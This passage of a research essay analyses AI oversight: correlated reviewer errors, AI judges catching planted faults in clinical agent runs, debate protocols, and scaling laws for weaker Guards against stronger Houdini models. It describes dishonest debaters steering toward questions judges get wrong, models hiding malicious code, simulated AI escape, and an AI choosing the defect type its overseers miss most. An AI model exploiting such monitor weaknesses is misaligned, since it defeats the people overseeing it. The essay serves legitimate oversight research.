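If one flag is enough to stop an output, adding reviewers also raises the false-alarm rate. If each of the three reviewers wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, and they do so independently, a sound output gets past all three 0.9³ = 73% of the time, so the combined false-alarm rate is 27%. If they all flag the same odd-looking outputs, the rate could stay as low as 10%.

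| Reviewers | Catch rate if all defects are alike | Catch rate if half are obvious and half subtle | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 10% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 19% |
| 3 | 82% | 61% | 27% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 78% | 65% |

Extra reviewers add so little in the mixed case because a defect that the first reviewer missed is probably a subtle one. The second reviewer catches only 21% of what the first missed, and the third catches 11% of what is left. For two reviewers, the general rule is

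chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate between defects

In the mixed case, this is 0.56² + 0.36² = 0.44, compared with 0.31 if all defects are alike, so the average catch rate is not enough to predict what a panel will catch. Differences in skill between reviewers do not cause the same problem if the company assigns reviewers at random.

A company could also ask one reviewer to flag more readily. Under the equal-variance model, a reviewer who flagged 27% of sound outputs would catch 70% of defects that are all alike, or 58% of the mixture. Three reviewers would catch 82% and 61%, which is clearly better in the first case but only slightly better in the second, for three times the work. The three also flag 22% of subtle defects and 27% of sound outputs, so they detect subtle defects no better than chance.

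Real defects seem to fall between these two cases. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people resolved 39% of the silent defects. If people's results were independent, at least one of three would resolve a defect 78% of the time. With three people picked at random from those who did each task, at least one would have resolved the defect 73% of the time on average, but only 25% of the time for the timetable defect.

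Reviewers catch more defects together when they have different strengths. If one reviewer catches 80% of the obvious defects and 8% of the subtle ones, and a colleague does the reverse, the two of them catch 82% of the total. Each averages 44%, so a manager comparing their averages would not see why they make a good pair. In a fully crossed study, where every reviewer checks every output, researchers could count how many defects each possible pair or trio catches.

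### Pooling AI reviewers

The same arithmetic applies to AI reviewers. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six older open-weight models as judges of AI agents that look up results and place orders in electronic health records. She started with 193 runs that had passed both a benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and made 416 faulty copies with one planted error each. Each judge saw the faulty and correct versions separately.

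Ghafouri measured discrimination as the share of faulty runs that judges flagged minus the share of the correct originals that they flagged. When the judges could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data from the health record, the best single judge scored 0.81. Combining all six judges raised the score only to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. A majority of the judges flagged 87% of the faults, compared with the at least 95% expected if their errors had been independent.

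| Planted fault | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Changed unit, such as mg for mEq | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Action reported but never taken | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Order that conflicts with a test result | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Misreported clinical value | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| All eight types | 84% | 87% | 71% |

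Majority voting helped with faults that most judges could detect, but worsened detection of misreported values, which the average judge caught less than half the time. Human panels would have the same problem. If two of the three reviewers in the earlier example had to agree before stopping an output, their false-alarm rate would fall to 3%, but their catch rate for subtle defects would fall from 8% to 2%.

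Stopping a run whenever any of the six judges objected would catch more misreported values. But it would stop about a third of the correct runs if the judges' false alarms were independent.

Adding the rule-based checker worked much better than adding more judges. The checker caught fewer faults than the average judge, but it caught different ones, and together with the majority vote it detected 97% of faults. The false alarm rate of this combination is less clear, because Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the correct runs, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them.

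In nine of 40 reviewed cases where a judge wrongly declared a run safe, the judge acknowledged in the explanation that the reported value contradicted the record. More evidence would not have prevented those nine misses, but a rule requiring judges to flag any contradiction might have.

These results are for AI judges and planted faults, so they don't show how much human reviewers' errors would overlap. Adding a person to an AI reviewer may help more than adding a second model, since Shi and colleagues found that human and AI errors overlap less than the errors of two models.

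### AI reviewers compared with human reviewers

If AI reviewers catch far more defects than people do, a company might reasonably give the AI most of the checking. The strongest evidence that AI reviewers catch far more comes from scientific papers with planted errors.

In a 2026 preprint, Brian and colleagues gave 15 language models a test that 607 human reviewers had taken in 2008. The reviewers read clinical-trial papers without knowing that researchers had planted errors in the methods, such as a flawed procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments. According to a Polish news report, Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the reviewers found 27% of the errors, the weakest model found 53%, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%.

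The models might have learned about the 2008 test papers in training, so the team also tested them on trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors, according to a Russian report, Гоменюк's *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (2026), so memorisation is unlikely to explain its score. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews blind against a fixed answer key. Since Anthropic also makes Opus 5.5, a sample graded by people would be reassuring.

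The low human catch rate is well supported. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each of the three papers and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. But these people were reviewing papers as usual, so the result doesn't show how many errors they would have found if told to look for them. The two models in Alharbi's study also found few errors without such an instruction.

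The 96% catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Still, the gap is large, and a human reviewer could add little on errors of these 14 types, since even finding everything Opus 5.5 missed would raise the catch rate by only four points. People are more likely to contribute by finding kinds of defects that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

Finding planted errors and writing a good review are different skills. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen academics for detailed feedback. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality.

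Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs. Incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

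These results do not include a catch rate because there was no answer key listing the papers' flaws. A judge could prefer a clear, thorough review that missed a fatal flaw to a clumsy one that found it. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Their closest result to a measure of oversight is the rate of incorrect claims, since an incorrect criticism is a kind of false alarm.

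The computational biologist Heng Li disputes the conclusion in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). Li objects that AI judges think like AI reviewers, and that the editors did not read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth. Li accepts that AI is good at finding errors but says the planted-error test has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences.

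King and Worthington anticipated part of the first objection by using a judge from a different company, rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style as a check, and comparing the reviews' claims with the papers. But models from different companies can still share blind spots, as Ghafouri's judges did, and rewriting the reviews would not reveal them. The objection about the editors seems stronger, because someone who hasn't studied a paper can't tell which flaws a review has missed.

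Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally don't rate AI reviews as better than human ones, but the evidence Li cites is more mixed. In one study, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. But at a large AI conference that added an AI review to each of about 23,000 papers, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. They also complained that the AI reviews were nitpicking, long-winded and weak on the big picture.

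Nitpicking matters more when someone has to answer every comment. The conference authors could ignore the AI's comments, but journals usually require authors to reply to each one. Similarly, a programmer can quickly dismiss a harmless warning from an AI reviewer, but having to answer every warning in writing could make the reviewer too time-consuming to use. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect a normal review process, so the burden of these false alarms is unknown.

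### What debate assumes about its human judge

On harder tasks, people may be unable to check an output directly, even with more reviewers, so they may need a scalable oversight method such as debate. For example, one AI system might argue that a program is safe while another attacks the weakest part of the argument. They narrow the dispute until only a simple question is left, and a person answers it.

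Debate works if the human judge is right about the final question, or is wrong only at random. It can fail if people are consistently wrong about some questions and a dishonest debater steers the dispute towards one of them.

Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at UK AISI, proposes a version of debate that tolerates some consistent errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions drawn from a distribution μ, although nobody knows which ones. To account for these errors, Bob, one of the debaters, can choose a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ and replace people's answers to them during the debate with whatever he likes.

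Suppose μ contains 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, Bob can overrule it and win. If she needs only a majority of 201 answers and all 201 favor her, Bob can reverse 100 and she still wins with 101. If people's real mistakes make up no more than 1% of μ, they are one of the sets Bob could have chosen, so an argument that survives every possible choice also survives those mistakes.

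The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, Bob could not write out his whole set of questions, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on random questions from μ would show whether it overrules too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

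A commenter on the proposal points out that the method may also reject true claims. If μ covers everything people might be asked, the questions about one refund program make up far less than 1% of it. Bob could overrule them all, and Alice could never show that the program is correct.

### Can anyone show that the fraction is small?

The choice of μ also matters because the debaters influence which questions people get. People might have an error rate ε of only 1% on the questions they normally see, but trained debaters could learn to ask mostly about that 1%. If debaters can make some questions up to L times as common as normal, the error rate could be as high as L × ε. With ε at 1% and L at 50, people could be wrong half the time.

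An average error rate on ordinary questions therefore can't show that debate is safe. Researchers would need to run trained debaters and sample the questions they put to people. They could then compare the answers of ordinary judges with those of expert teams who have much more time. If 299 randomly sampled questions produced no errors, the researchers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would require about 3,000 questions with no errors. These sample sizes are sufficient only if errors are independent, so a study with a few judges and closely related questions would need more.

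The weak point is the expert teams' own error rate. If they are wrong about 2% of the questions, they cannot establish that ordinary judges are wrong about less than 1%. Irving replies that spending more on better answers gives researchers "some purchase" on ε. That seems right for questions that experts can eventually settle, but not for less clear-cut ones.

Further training may also change the questions the debaters ask, just as it can change the mix of defects that reviewers face. Researchers would have to freeze the debaters during the measurement and repeat it after further training. They could also pay people, or train AI systems, to search for questions that judges get wrong. Finding many would show that the assumption is false, but such questions might exist even if the search found none.

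Irving also suggests raising ε until the debaters can no longer do useful work, then lowering it slightly. This would give as much protection as possible while keeping the debaters useful, but it wouldn't show that people's real error rate is below the chosen value.

### How the capability gap affects success

Even if the method is sound, the overseer may be too weak for the system she oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much this matters in games where one AI model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini. Each model gets separate Elo ratings, like a chess player's, for its skill in the two roles. The Guard's chance of winning is

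1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They assume that skill in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line and levels off.

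In the debate game, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. When models hid malicious code in programs, more capable attackers won more often, but mainly because their hidden code was more likely to work. Their working code was no better at fooling the Guard. This is mildly encouraging, though the hidden code was simple and often obvious to people.

Instead of having a weak model oversee a much stronger one directly, developers could go in steps. The weak model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table shows two invented examples for a total gap of 400 points, in which skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability:

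| Steps | Success if Guard and Houdini are evenly matched at equal ability | Success if the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Smaller steps help only if the task already favours the overseer, and even then too many steps create too many chances to fail. For a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. The rates are lower for stronger systems. For comparison, they note that US rules require the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year.

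These estimates come from games between models that are now old, with no people acting as Guards, so they are not forecasts for today's systems. A person's general ability won't rise with each new generation of models, so if people oversee every generation directly, the gap in ability will keep growing unless better tools make up for it. To find out how quickly human oversight success falls as that gap grows, researchers would have to test comparable overseers against several models of different ability.

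### What a claim about oversight should state

If a company says only that trained staff review every output and catch 60% of defects, readers can't judge how safe the process is. The invented example below gives the details they would need. Its intervals use the same division of variance as the earlier catch-rate example.

| What to state | Example for refund programs |
|---|---|
| Overseers | 12 analysts, chosen at random from the 80 who do this work |
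| Kinds of defect | 60 planted defects, 12 in each of five categories |
| Time and help allowed | 10 minutes per program, with the order list but no AI assistant |
| Prevalence | 50% in the test, about 2% in daily work |
| Catch rate | 60% (95% interval: 49% to 71%) |
| False-alarm rate | 8% (2% to 14%) |
| Worst category | Missing records: 25% caught (9% to 41%) |

The category with the lowest catch rate matters because an average can hide a complete failure. In Ghafouri's study, the benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted faults but none of the 38 runs that skipped a required laboratory check. The lowest rate also matters if an AI system is trying to get something past its overseers, since it could choose the kind of defect they are worst at finding.

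Researchers should define the categories before they see the results, because at least one category is likely to look bad by chance. If overseers catch 60% of the defects in each of ten categories, and each category has ten independent defects, the lowest observed rate will be 40% or less about five times in six. Retesting the worst category with new defects would show whether the weakness is real.

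If 20 of every 1,000 refund programs are defective and the test rates hold in daily work, the analysts will approve about 8 of the defective programs and raise about 78 false alarms. If the defect in all 20 is missing records, they will approve 15. In practice, the prevalence effect could increase the number of missed defects in both cases.
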